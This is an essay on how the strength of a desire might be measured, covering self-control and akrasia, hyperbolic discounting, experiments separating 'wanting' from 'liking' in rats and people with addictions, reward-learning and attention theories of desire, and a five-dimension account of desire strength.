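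Mele (1998) thinks that this underestimates people, who can also control themselves deliberately. In one of his examples, Ian most wants to go on watching golf on television, although he thinks it best to get back to work. He can try to talk himself into switching off the television while he watches. He is still doing what he most wants to do, and if the attempt works, he will soon want to stop. In another example, Fred has a biscuit in his hand and most wants to eat it straight away. Because acting takes time, he may be able to say "Stop!" to himself before he takes a bite, just as Mele's driver had time not to turn when he saw the dog.

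Fred says "Stop!" intentionally, so he must have some motivation to say it. Presumably that motivation doesn't have to be stronger than his motivation to eat, because he could say it and still eat. If the command works, it changes what he is most motivated to do. On Mele's account, then, people resist their strongest desire by making it no longer the strongest.

Chandra Sripada thinks that self-control can be more impressive than this, and that people can resist a desire for a long time even while it remains their strongest. He distinguishes a deliberative system from an emotional one, and holds that only the deliberative system has willpower. When two desires simply compete, the stronger one wins. But if a person uses willpower to support the weaker one, she can stop the stronger from producing action. The law of desire therefore doesn't apply when people use willpower. Sripada (2020) later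 gives a similar account, on which self-control stops states such as emotions and cravings from leading to action, as when a famished person resists eating.

Sripada's evidence comes from exposure therapy, in which patients confront what they fear. One patient, Paul, was once so afraid of heights that he turned down his dream job because the only way up to the office was a glass lift. After a dozen sessions, he puts on a harness and climbs down the fire escape of a tall building. Patients rate their distress from 0 to 100 during these sessions, and Paul's rating often goes above 80. Sripada infers that throughout the climb, Paul's strongest desire is to get away from the height.

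Mele replies that a rating of distress doesn't measure motivational force. Therapists teach patients that the physical signs of fear need not mean they are in danger, so Paul's fear may move him less than it used to even if it still feels terrible. He has clearly changed a lot since he refused to take the lift. If we could measure force exactly, Mele suggests, Paul's motivation to take the next step down might be 51 and his motivation not to might be 49, or the reverse. His distress ratings give us little reason to prefer either hypothesis.

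Mele's objection seems right. If strength means felt intensity, Paul probably does act against his strongest desire all the way down, and that needn't seem paradoxical. The puzzle arises only if strength means motivational force, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would settle it. If we gave Paul some difficult sums to do on the way down and he climbed back up, Sripada could say that the sums had used up the willpower holding back Paul's strongest desire, while Mele could say that they had stopped Paul from keeping his motivation to climb down stronger than his motivation to flee. Mele allows that people might sometimes act on a weaker desire, but he hasn't yet seen good evidence that they do.

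People can also use self-control against their better judgement. Mele's example is Bruce, a boy who thinks it best not to join his friends in breaking into a house. He goes along anyway, and has to master his fear to pick the lock. In one of Koi's examples, Jenny has decided it is best to retire from a sport that has injured her and that she now resents, but she goes on forcing herself to train. Koi concludes that people use self-control to keep to their intentions despite a competing motive, whether or not they think those intentions are good. So if we see someone struggling against a temptation, we can't assume that she thinks it best to resist.

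### Preferences that reverse

Many temptations are strong only when they are near. Psychologists often represent this with a hyperbolic formula:

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

Here *V* is what a reward is worth to someone now, *A* is what it would be worth to her if she could have it at once, *D* is the delay before she gets it, and *k* is how steeply she discounts delayed rewards. One explanation for this discounting, which Sinhababu takes up from Hume, is that we imagine things more vividly when they are close in time.

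Suppose a singer has a party on Thursday and an audition four days later, on Monday. The party is worth 50 to her and singing well at the audition is worth 100, but if she goes to the party she will lose her voice. Let *k* be 1 per day.

| When she compares them | Party | Audition |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days before the party | 50/11 ≈ 4.5 | 100/15 ≈ 6.7 |
| Three days before the party | 50/4 = 12.5 | 100/8 = 12.5 |
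| As the party begins | 50/1 = 50 | 100/5 = 20 |

Ten days before the party, she prefers the audition. A week later she is indifferent, and after that she prefers the party, though she has learned nothing new about either.

Some ways of discounting the future do not have this result. Suppose each day of delay took a fifth off a reward's remaining value. When the party began, it would be worth 50 to her and the audition about 41. Ten days earlier, they would be worth about 5.4 and 4.4. She would prefer the party both times, because the ten extra days of waiting would shrink both values in the same proportion. On the hyperbolic formula, those ten days reduce the party's value from 50 to 4.5 but the audition's only from 20 to 6.7.

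Her preference on Thursday explains why she went to the party. Her desire to go was the more forceful one by then, so she did what she most wanted to do at the time. But her earlier preference seems to be a better guide to how much she wants each thing. The test for motivational force compares desires when all else is equal, and on Thursday it isn't, because one reward is four days further away. If she could have either at once, she would choose the audition, by 100 to 50. When both are far enough away, the four-day gap makes hardly any difference, and the ratio between their values gets close to the same 2 to 1.

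One could object that part of what she wants on Thursday is to go to a party *tonight*, so ignoring the delay changes the desire. That would be a good objection if she were thirsty and wanted water, but it is less convincing about a party if she would have been just as happy to go to one the week after.

But the more distant view is not always the better one. Richard Holton gives the example of someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. If he gets thirsty and drinks, his thirst is better evidence of what he wants than his resolution is.

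The singer is akratic only if she still thinks, as she leaves for the party, that she would do better to stay at home. If by Thursday she thinks that going would be better, she has changed her mind and is acting on her judgement. Holton would still call her weak-willed if she had resolved to stay in because she expected to be tempted, and then gave up the resolution too easily. He takes weakness of will to be a failure to keep such resolutions, not a failure to act on one's judgement.

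### Did she simply want what she did?

A sceptic might say that the singer just wanted to go to the party. If he means that this desire had the most force, he is probably right, and anyone who rejects Davidson's principle 2 can agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. M. Hare went much further. He held that judging that you ought to do something means accepting a command to yourself, and that you can't sincerely accept a command and then disobey it when you are able to obey. On this view, if the singer was able to stay at home, she can't really have judged that she ought to, and may have meant only that most people would say she should. Aristotle thought that an akratic person may know better only in the way that a drunk man knows the verses of Empedocles he is muttering.

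Davidson is certain that there are clear-eyed akratic actions, but admits that nobody can prove it. People sometimes say they ought to do something when they don't really think so. But a sceptic who explains every apparent case of akrasia this way risks making a claim that no evidence could count against. If a man says every evening that he should clean his room and then spends the evening online, the sceptic says he preferred to be online. When the man finally cleans the room, the sceptic says the mess had become bad enough for him to prefer cleaning.

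Repeated regret is some evidence against the sceptic. If the woman with her phone had stayed up and regretted it only once, she might have misjudged how tired she would be. After thirty such mornings, she knows while she is scrolling how she will feel the next day. The sceptic can reply that she thinks scrolling is worth it, as a wedding guest may think the wine is worth a hangover. But the guest, unlike the woman, will probably say the next day that it was, and won't be looking for ways to avoid drinking at the next wedding.

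The sceptic has more trouble explaining why people bind themselves in advance. Suppose the woman pays for an app that locks her phone at midnight. If scrolling had been at the top of a single, stable ranking, she would be paying to lose what she most wanted. Perhaps she is paying to avoid the strain of resisting, but then she must expect to want to resist. A better explanation for the sceptic is that her ranking changes during the evening, as the singer's did over ten days. At nine o'clock she most wants to be asleep by midnight, but at midnight she most wants to scroll. This explains both the app and the regret. But then the sceptic can no longer say that what she did at midnight shows what she wants, and anyone inferring her wants from her choices has to decide which choices to rely on.

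The app shows only what she thought at nine o'clock, so it doesn't prove that she is acting against her judgement while she scrolls. An attempt to stop herself while scrolling would be better evidence. Suppose that at one in the morning, still scrolling, she messages her flatmate to come and take the phone away. Like Ian in front of the golf, she is trying to stop what she is doing while she does it. If the sceptic says that she thinks it best to go on scrolling, he has to explain why she sent the message. Saying instead that she couldn't stop would leave him to explain why she would have dropped the phone at once if she had smelled smoke.

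## Experiments on wanting, liking and craving

Neuroscientists have found that the pull of a reward on behaviour, which they call "wanting", can change without the pleasure of consuming it, which they call "liking", and vice versa. They have studied this for decades, mostly in rats and in people with addictions. The woman who scrolls through her phone at one in the morning with little enjoyment is an invented case, but these experiments come close to testing whether what moves real people most is generally what gives them the most pleasure.

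Wanting is a kind of motivational force. Liking is one kind of felt intensity. It is the pleasure of having the thing, such as the pleasure of tasting sugar. It differs from pleasure at the news that one will get the thing, and from craving, which can be unpleasant. So an experiment that separates wanting from liking doesn't show whether wanting can also be separated from craving.

### Measuring wanting and liking

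Researchers measure wanting by what an animal or person does to get something. They might record whether a rat approaches a lever, how hard it works for food, or which of two rewards it chooses. They can also ask people how much they would pay.

People can rate how much they enjoy a milkshake, but rats can't, so researchers study rats' facial reactions. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats do much the same. Researchers infuse a solution into a rat's mouth through a tube, film the rat, and count how often it sticks out its tongue or gapes.

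*Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that how much a rat eats depends on wanting as well as liking, because the rat has to go to the food and start eating. When the solution arrives directly in its mouth, the rat can react to the taste without having wanted it.

Researchers also measure liking by how rats lick sugar solution. Rats lick in bursts, which get smaller when the solution is weaker. According to *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy*, drugs that block the brain chemical dopamine also make the bursts smaller, which suggests that they dull the rats' pleasure. Studies of facial reactions have not found that these drugs reduce pleasure. One plausible explanation is that licking is voluntary, so smaller bursts may show weaker wanting, but this assumes that facial reactions are the better measure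 of pleasure. Neither measure proves that a rat consciously enjoys anything.

### Rats that like sugar but don't pursue it

In the 1980s the dominant theory was that dopamine produces the pleasure of food and drugs. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge (2024) recall that they believed this too, until experiments on taste changed their minds.

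In one of these experiments, researchers injected rats' brains with a toxin that removed 98–99% of the dopamine from the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum, two regions important for motivation. The rats never ate or drank on their own, and they didn't pursue any other reward. But when the researchers infused a sweet solution into their mouths, their facial reactions were normal. If dopamine produced pleasure, the rats should have stopped reacting happily to sugar.

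These reactions could still change in either direction, as we would expect if they reflected how much the rats liked the taste and had not become mere reflexes. After training designed to put the rats off a sweet taste, they gaped and shook their heads at it. A drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine increased their signs of liking for another sweet taste.

Dopamine is also important for movement, so perhaps the rats wanted the sugar as much as ever but couldn't move to get it. The opposite experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. When researchers stimulated rats' dopamine systems, the rats pursued and ate more food but showed no more signs of liking it.

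### How addiction could increase wanting alone

Robinson and Berridge use the name "incentive salience" for the kind of wanting that depends on dopamine. A reward with incentive salience grabs an animal's attention and draws the animal towards it. A cue for the reward, such as the smell of coffee, can do the same.

Robinson and Berridge first published their incentive-sensitisation theory of addiction in 1993. According to the theory, repeated use of an addictive drug can make the dopamine systems of vulnerable people react much more strongly to the drug and to cues for it. This sensitisation can last for years after they stop taking the drug. Because it increases wanting but not liking, the drug attracts them more and more even if they enjoy it no more than before.

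Suppose a man who gave up cocaine two years ago runs into his old dealer and feels a sudden urge to buy some. He has no withdrawal symptoms and doesn't expect to enjoy the drug much. If he relapses, that is hard to explain with the older theory that addicted people take drugs mainly to escape the distress of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs to relieve distress, and that withdrawal may also increase wanting, but they point out that people often relapse when they are not in distress.

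Other researchers explain addiction by habit. The psychologist Guthrie told a visitor that eating an apple was a good way to avoid smoking, and the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking as he spoke. The woman with her phone may be scrolling out of habit too. Robinson and Berridge reply that addicted people often have to find money, track down a supplier and negotiate a price, which takes more ingenuity than a fixed habit allows. If the woman kept inventing new ways round the app that locks her phone, we would have the same reason to doubt that she was scrolling from habit alone.

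The theory doesn't require people to enjoy drugs less as they become addicted, since wanting can grow while liking stays the same, though some critics object that there is little evidence that they do. Others doubt that the theory covers opioid addiction, because they think taking opioids doesn't have to involve the dopamine systems it describes. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, argue that it does, but acknowledge that this is controversial.

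In their 2024 review, they claim a consensus that dopamine's main role in reward is to produce wanting. But they also quote prominent addiction researchers who still link a loss of dopamine to a loss of pleasure, so the consensus is not complete. Even if the theory were wrong about addiction, the experiments on dopamine-depleted rats would still be evidence that liking can survive without wanting.

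### Rats that pursue what they dislike

Rats can also be drawn to something that only hurts them. An ordinary rat that touches an electrified rod gets a mildly painful shock and avoids the rod after one or two encounters. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, researchers stimulated the amygdala, a part of the brain, whenever rats encountered the rod. These rats hovered over the rod, touched it again and again, and climbed over a barrier to reach it. When the researchers paired the same stimulation with sugar, rats pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, and when they paired it with cocaine, rats did the reverse.

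Robinson and Berridge report that the stimulation does not increase liking and that the shocks remain unpleasant. If they are right, the rats were working hard for something that gave them no pleasure, even if they wanted the stimulation and only put up with the shock.

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson (a different Robinson) and Berridge (2013) report an experiment in which rats were suddenly drawn to a cue they had always avoided. They trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever always came before an infusion of water as salty as the Dead Sea, which made the rats gape. Another came before sugar, and a third predicted nothing. The rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

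After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe shortage of sodium, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, the researchers presented the salt lever without any salt. The rats approached it the first time it appeared that day, and within seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not increase, and they still ignored the third lever. The rats had not yet tasted the salt in their new state, so they could not have learned that it was now pleasant.

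The researchers explain this with an equation from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Leaving out rewards further in the future, we can write it as

pull of the cue = *r* + log *κ*

Here *r* is the value the animal has learned to expect, and *κ* represents the present state of its brain and body. If the animal is in the same state as during training, *κ* is 1 and log *κ* is 0, so the pull equals the learned value. Suppose *r* is −2 for the salt lever. If a shortage of sodium raises *κ* to 150, the natural logarithm of *κ* is about 5, and the pull becomes about +3. The lever now attracts the rats, although they still remember how nasty the salt was.

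This experiment separates wanting from remembered pleasure, but not from present pleasure. When the rats later tasted the salt, they showed 40 times as many signs of liking as on any previous day. Most had already shown some signs of liking towards the lever alone. This fits Smithies's view quite well, since he ties desire to pleasure in the thought of getting something, not to memories of enjoying it. The rats that climb back to the electrified rod are much harder for him to explain, unless some part of the prospect pleases them.

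The extent of dopamine's role in the rats' interest in salt is also uncertain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens affected how much water animals drank but not their appetite for salt. The rats' behaviour still changed, even if another mechanism was responsible.

Robinson and Berridge mention another result that conflicts with the simple model in which motivation is a desire's strength multiplied by the chance of success. A cue that predicts a reward half the time attracts rats more strongly than a cue that predicts it every time, whereas the model implies that it should attract them half as much. Hume's remark that uncertainty strengthens the dominant passion fits this result better. But approaching the cue did not improve the rats' chances of getting the reward, so the simple model may still work for deliberate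 choices between rewards.

### Wanting and liking in people

Parkinson's disease reduces dopamine, so patients can describe something like the state of the dopamine-depleted rats. Robinson and Berridge report that patients gave normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about these and other rewards. Like Tully's depressed people who have only motivational anhedonia, they still enjoyed things they no longer made much effort to get.

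Some drugs for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of the patients who take them may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble, shop or binge on food. Some patients take far more of the drug L-dopa than their doctors prescribe, and sometimes visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. Yet they don't necessarily like their medication more than other patients do. Addiction can develop in a similar way. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who became addicted to alcohol said they wanted it more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

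Healthy people can also want something more while liking it less. In the first of two experiments in *Lusting while loathing* (Litt, Khan and Shiv, 2010), people who failed to win a prize were willing to pay more for it than people who won it, but were more likely to trade it away if they eventually got it.

Trading something away is also a choice, so this result alone doesn't show that wanting and liking differed at any one time. The losers may have wanted the prize strongly only until they had it, much as the singer's preference changed before her party. The second experiment is better evidence because it compared choices with evaluations. Failing to get an expected reward made people choose an item more often but evaluate it more negatively. *Wanting, liking, and preference construction* likewise found that how much people like a face can differ from how much it motivates them.

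### Craving and relapse

An experiment that Fischman described suggests that people can want something, in the sense of being drawn to it, without feeling any craving for it. She let cocaine users press either of two buttons for an injection. One day, one button delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too low to produce feelings of pleasure or arousal, or any measurable effect on the heart. The users said that both buttons were worthless, and often insisted that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

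It would be odd to say that these people felt a stronger craving for what the cocaine button delivered, since they thought both buttons delivered the same thing. Robinson and Berridge take the case to show wanting without conscious desire, which is reasonable if wanting just means being drawn to something. But the users did not intentionally choose cocaine over salt water, so the case is not a counterexample to any view about which desire people intentionally act on. Their case may be more like that of the woman who tends to stutter but has no desire to.

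Drug users who relapse usually know what they are taking, and many of them crave it first. Robinson and Berridge cite a meta-analysis of 237 studies, with 51,788 participants, on whether craving and reactions to drug cues predict later drug use. A one-unit increase in these measures went with about twice the odds of using the drug or relapsing (odds ratio 2.05). For example, if people with one score had a 20% chance of relapsing, people who scored one unit higher would have about a 34% chance. Craving reported in the presence of drug cues was a better predictor, with an odds ratio of 3.01. Predictions were more accurate for the same day than for later weeks or months.

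These results support taking reports of craving seriously, but the overall correlation was only about 0.2, so the measures accounted for about 4% of the variation in outcomes. There were also signs that studies finding no link had gone unpublished. Correcting for this reduced the ratio to 1.31, though such corrections are unreliable when results vary as widely as these did. *Psychological factors predicting patients' risk of relapse*, a review of 45 studies of people in treatment, found only some indication that craving may predict relapse to certain drugs.

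Even a much closer link would not show that people act on whichever desire feels strongest. To show that, we would need to compare each person's craving with how strongly she felt the desire to stay off the drug. Someone who rates her craving at 6 out of 10 and relapses may have felt her desire to abstain at 3 or at 8.

Burdman noted that addicted people rarely rate their cravings near the top of the scale. Their cravings may be weaker in a laboratory, without the usual cues, but many cravings may really be moderate. Yet people with addictions go back to drugs despite great harm to themselves.

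Repetition may explain part of this. Robinson and Berridge point out that an addicted person may resist an urge many times, but one failure may lead to a relapse. Suppose she has ten cravings a day and a 99% chance of resisting each, independently of the others. Her chance of resisting all 300 cravings in a month is then 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She will probably give in at least once, even though no single craving is hard to resist. Burdman thinks the frequency of her cravings is itself a kind of strength, but this calculation doesn't depend on whether he is right.

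### Incentive salience and ordinary desire

These experiments don't settle what it is to want something. Hofmann, Kotabe and colleagues (2015), in a chapter on the psychology of desire, identify desire with incentive salience and not with liking. But they also say that the core emotional experience of desire is a feeling of wanting. The cocaine users didn't feel that they wanted one button more than the other, so one description can apply where the other doesn't.

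Neuroscientists often put "wanting" in quotation marks because they don't mean quite what other people mean by it. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* quotes the explanation that wanting in the sense of incentive salience need not involve a conscious goal. Ordinary wanting often does, as when a woman wants her brother's operation to succeed. She has a definite outcome in mind, and she may go on wanting it all day without encountering a reminder of it.

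An animal can even be drawn to a cue without pursuing the reward as a goal. Mike Robinson and Berridge contrast their rats with rats in earlier experiments that had learned actions that produced salt. When the earlier rats first became short of sodium, they did not perform those actions until they had tasted salt while short of it. A shortage of sodium seems able to make a cue for salt attractive before it makes a rat try to get salt. If ordinary desire involves acting for the sake of an outcome, Robinson and Berridge's rats, which nibbled the salt lever, may not have wanted salt in that sense.

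*On Strength of Desires* (2026), the abstract of a conference paper, uses the difference between wanting and liking to argue against theories that explain desire by pleasure. It then argues that desires are not just dispositions to act, because reflexes, habits and conditioned responses to cues dispose us to act without any desire. These two arguments are hard to combine. If responses to cues don't involve desire, the rats at the electrified rod may not desire it, so they can't be used to show that desire is possible without pleasure. The first argument needs examples of planned action, such as patients visiting several neurologists to get a drug they like no more than others do.

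More precise measurements wouldn't remove this difficulty. Suppose we could measure exactly how much incentive salience an email has for the woman who compulsively checks her messages, and how much she likes reading it. If the first number were high and the second low, we would know why she keeps checking. But two people could accept both numbers and still disagree about whether she badly wants to read her email, because they disagree about which number measures the strength of her desire.

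Our purpose in measuring a desire's strength still gives us some reason to choose one notion of strength over another. We can predict whether a rat will go back to the electrified rod from how strongly the rod draws it, but it is very hard to believe that each shock makes the rat's life go better. Heathwood can accept that the shocks don't benefit the rat if the rod merely moves it and doesn't genuinely attract it, but the rat's behaviour looks a lot like attraction. To rule out any benefit, he would have to say that nothing can genuinely appeal to an animal unless the animal takes some pleasure in it or in the prospect of it.

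## Other measures: learning, attention, and several dimensions at once

A parent who wants his child Cecilia to do well may do less to help her when he is tired, though he seems to want it as much as ever. His feelings can also mislead us about how strong his desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he may feel terrible at the idea of a dog biting her but much less bothered by the idea of her getting chicken pox, even if he thinks the two would harm her about equally. Chicken pox seems to bother him less because he expects a child to get it at some point. Perhaps his actions and feelings are both effects of something steadier, and we should measure that instead.

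### Strength as power to drive learning

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argues that desire is connected with action, pleasure and reward, but that only the connection with reward is essential. He holds that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of desire's familiar effects on what people do, feel and think about, and that the system's own output is a kind of unconscious learning. He and Nomy Arpaly defend the theory again in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). They say that to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, and that a reward is whatever triggers this learning.

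Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, retells their example of Juan, who is learning to dance. His partner approaches, he takes a matching step back, and she smiles. If his brain releases a positive learning signal in response, he becomes more likely to step back next time, and the smile was a reward. In that case, Juan wanted her to smile, or wanted something her smile indicated, such as her approval.

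On this theory, a desire's strength is how much learning its apparent satisfaction would cause. We have to be careful about what this means, because the learning signal also depends on expectations:

learning signal = reward received − reward expected

Pober describes a 1992 experiment in which monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the correct lever when a light blinked. At first, their dopamine systems responded when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, their dopamine systems responded to the light and no longer to the juice, because there was nothing left to learn. But the monkeys surely still wanted the juice. If a desire were only as strong as the learning signal, it would lose its strength whenever its satisfaction became certain, and a father who was sure he would see his daughter again would hardly want to see her.

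The theory avoids this result if we measure strength by the reward received rather than by the signal. Suppose the juice has a reward value of 8, a monkey expects 0 at first, and each trial closes half the gap between what it expects and what it gets. The signals when the juice arrives are then 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on, but the juice contributes 8 to the calculation every time. Schroeder's wording allows for this, because he says that to desire something is to be organised so that representations of it would contribute to reward signals. A student who wants to graduate stays organised in this way while she sleeps, so the theory also covers standing desires.

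A desire can then stay equally strong while its usual effects vary. If Goddard's brain would still have treated being at his son's wedding as a great reward, he could have wanted to be there as much as ever while he lay in bed. Depression would have kept the desire from motivating him without weakening it.

### Reward received or reward expected?

Pober thinks Arpaly and Schroeder are wrong to measure desire by the reward received. Marge has never tasted frog legs, and the thought of them disgusts her, but she tries them at a dinner party to be polite and loves them. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. Years later his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it far too sweet. If desire depended on the reward received, Marge would have wanted frog legs all along, and Homer wouldn't have wanted the Milky Way.

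Pober suggests that Arpaly and Schroeder could explain this by saying that Marge always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do, while Homer wanted a certain taste and wrongly thought the Milky Way would provide it. But it is more natural to say that Homer wanted the Milky Way and was disappointed, and that Marge came to want frog legs only after trying them. So Pober proposes that to desire something is to expect it to be rewarding. This expectation belongs to the reward system and need not match what the person believes. His main argument is that desires move people to get things, so they must take effect before people have those things, and therefore before they have received any reward from them.

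Arpaly and Schroeder had considered and rejected this view, arguing that predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober replies that desires already involve representations on Arpaly and Schroeder's account, so it is unclear why desires can't represent how things will be.

The reward expected and the reward received differ most in addiction. On Pober's reading of the evidence, the reward systems of addicted people keep predicting more reward from the drug than it delivers. Their desire for it is therefore weaker than their behaviour suggests if we measure desire by reward received, but not if we measure it by reward expected. Arpaly and Schroeder accept that the desire is weaker, and use this to explain why addiction is a partial excuse. We would think badly of someone who left infant children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine, but worse of someone who did it to watch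 a football match. They attribute the behaviour that the desire doesn't explain to habit, and say that addicted people's cravings are out of proportion to their desire.

The reviewer of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is not convinced. People can often stop a tic once they notice it, but noticing an addiction does little to weaken it, so habit seems a poor explanation of addiction. Strong desires also take up more and more attention when they go unsatisfied, so we may have no reason to think that cravings exaggerate the strength of the desire. This suggestion is plausible, but it assumes that craving is a good guide to strength, which Arpaly and Schroeder deny.

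The learning theory therefore contains a version of the conflict it seemed to avoid. Expected reward is close to what moves a person, while received reward is closer to what she gets from acting. Someone who says that desire is a state of the reward system still has to say which state, and that choice determines how much an addicted person counts as wanting the drug.

### Does this kind of learning need desire?

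Even if Arpaly and Schroeder have chosen the right quantity, their theory is far from what people ordinarily mean by "desire". On their theory, a creature that could neither move nor feel could still have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn in the right way. It could want sunny days without enjoying the sun, minding the clouds, or being inclined to do anything about either, whereas Strawson's weather watchers at least have feelings. Burdman adds that the theory fits best with the view that nobody ever consciously experiences a desire, which is hard to believe.

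A defender can reply that scientists often discover surprising things about familiar kinds. People could identify water long before anyone knew its chemistry. Pober, who shares this approach with Arpaly and Schroeder, recommends starting with the role we associate with desire, chiefly causing intentional action, and finding out what in the brain plays that role.

This is a reasonable method, but it requires a single system to underlie all desires. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the possibility that some desires come from judgements about what would be best, and depend on the dopamine system only to produce action. Some researchers also doubt that the dopamine system computes reward at all. We would also want the brain's reward values to have some connection to the ordinary signs of desire before we called them strengths of desire. If a clean office had a very high reward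 value for someone who never enjoyed the thought of it, never thought about it unprompted, and would not press a button to get it, we would have little reason to say that she badly wanted one.

Another objection is that such learning can occur without desire. *On Strength of Desires* points out that reward-based learning also produces habits and conditioned responses to cues, and that these may not involve representing the reward or its value. In the experiments it cites, researchers train an animal to do something for food and then make the food unappealing. If the animal keeps doing it, it is apparently not acting for the sake of the food. Schroeder could reply that the animal must still have registered the food during training, or it would not have learned the habit. The experiments show that the animal's behaviour no longer depends on wanting the food, but not that it learned without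 ever wanting it.

A variation on Quinn's radio man is a harder case for the learning theory. The original man is merely disposed to turn on radios, so the theory correctly denies that he wants them on. Pober mentions a modified version in which the man's reward system also produces the right kind of learning signal when he turns on a radio, though he still gets no pleasure from doing so and sees no reason to do it. The theory seems to imply that this man wants the radios on, and wants it very much if their reward value is high. But the hidden signal doesn't make it much more plausible that he wants them on.

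### Attention and belief about what is good

When people want something badly, they find it hard to stop thinking about it. Kavanagh, Andrade and May (2005) write in *Imaginary Relish and Exquisite Torture* that if you imagine a cup of coffee when you would really enjoy one, the thought captures your attention from the start. Burdman, citing McInerney's *Strength of desire* (2004), describes Renata, a teenage guitarist who wants an electric guitar. She thinks about it several times a day, compares models, imagines how people will react, and plans how to get the money. Once she thinks of it, she has trouble returning to what she was doing.

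In T. M. Scanlon's version of an attention-based theory, someone desires something if the thought of it keeps occurring to her in a favourable light, so that her attention turns insistently to apparent reasons for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that desire also directs attention to things other than apparent reasons. If Katie wants Ohio State to win a football game, she will notice news about the game and people discussing it, even if they mention no reason to want Ohio State to win.

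*On Strength of Desires*, the 2026 conference abstract, allows for this by defining strength more broadly as a desire's power to influence attention. It reaches this view partly by ruling out other measures. It appeals to wanting without liking, but that is no objection to measuring strength by craving. It argues against motivational force on the grounds that people can want impossible things without being disposed to act, and that a belief, repression, or the lack of the physical or psychological conditions for acting may leave a strong desire with no power over action.

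The argument about impossible desires is good. When a woman can do nothing to help with her brother's operation, her attention may well show how much she wants it to succeed. But the other cases mainly show that something can prevent a desire from producing action, which the dispositional measure already allows for.

The same obstacles can affect attention. Repression keeps a desire out of a person's thoughts, and a father who is confident that he will see his daughter is free to think about his work. A supporter of the attention theory can say that the father is disposed to think of little else if he loses that confidence. That seems right, but someone who measures strength by motivational force can also appeal to dispositions, so attention has no advantage here.

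Some things, such as a car crash or a tune we hate, can attract our attention without our wanting them. Scanlon's requirement that the thought occur in a favourable light excludes these cases, but it can also change which desire counts as stronger. The woman scrolling at one in the morning has her attention on her phone, which suggests that on the broader definition she wants to scroll more than she wants to sleep. Yet sleep keeps occurring to her in a favourable light. *On Strength of Desires* claims that attention explains why cravings seem irresistible better than power over action does. Attention may explain why cravings are so tiring to resist, but the paper's abstract is too short to show that attention is the better explanation in general.

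Seeing something in Scanlon's favourable light is partly evaluating it, and some philosophers make evaluation central to desire. If wanting something involves believing it good, a desire's strength might be the strength of that belief. This could mean either how confident someone is that the thing is good or how good she believes it to be. Confidence is the wrong measure, because she can be certain that a biscuit would be slightly good and only fairly confident that a new career would be wonderful, without wanting the biscuit more. Measuring strength by how good she believes each thing to be avoids that problem, but not the objection that Burdman takes from Michael Stocker. A depressed man who thinks he deserves nothing good may strongly want bad things to happen to him because they are bad. Babies and animals also have desires, though it is doubtful that they have beliefs about what is good.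 We could say instead that the desired thing only has to *seem* good, or that the man's brain treats it as a reward while he judges it bad, but then his beliefs would no longer measure the strength of his desire.

### Five dimensions of strength

Burdman concludes that we should stop looking for a single measure. He thinks feeling, motivational force and valuation, which includes a desire's power to shape learning, are all real dimensions of strength. He adds two more for standing desires. Persistence is how long a desire lasts and how well it survives things that might undermine it. Recurrence is how often it becomes active, as Renata's desire for a guitar does several times a day.

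His example of persistence is the professional athlete, who trains for hours every day, follows a strict diet and lives with constant pressure. She has many chances to stop wanting to compete, but she still does. Addicted people's desires are also persistent, since they often continue despite serious harm that the people themselves blame on the drug.

Burdman argues that these dimensions are distinct because a desire can be strong in one and weak in another:

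| Desire | Strong in | Weak in |
|---|---|---|
| A psychiatrist's attraction to her patient | Feeling | Force |
| A pregnant woman's sudden craving for strawberries, which she doesn't usually like | Feeling and force | Persistence and recurrence |
| The desire for a war to end, in someone sure he can do nothing about it | Recurrence | Force |
| An addicted person's desire for a drug | Persistence and recurrence | Feeling, on many occasions |

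The case of the depressed man who wants bad things for himself shows that explicit valuation can diverge from the other dimensions. Burdman admits that he has not considered every combination, and he gives no case that clearly separates persistence from recurrence, but such cases are easy to find. Someone may want for thirty years to see the northern lights but think of it only every other winter, while someone else may think about a new acquaintance forty times a day and forget him by the end of the month.

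The dimensions can still affect one another. Desires that feel intense may usually be forceful too, just as taller people usually weigh more even though height and weight are different measures. Burdman also compares desires with emotions, which many theorists now describe as having several characteristic aspects, including feeling, evaluation and motivation. He cites a similar definition from the American Psychological Association, which defines the strength of an attitude as the extent to which it persists, resists change, influences how people process information, and guides behaviour.

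A critic might object that persistence and recurrence aren't kinds of strength. A week of drizzle is not heavy rain, and a person who has a mild headache every afternoon doesn't have a strong headache. The objection has some force against recurrence, and against persistence if that means only how long a desire lasts. It works less well against the example of the athlete, because we call something strong when it is hard to break. Burdman could also reply that the critic is thinking of single episodes of desire, while he is describing the lasting disposition to have them, just as a tendency to get headaches can be strong even if each headache is mild.

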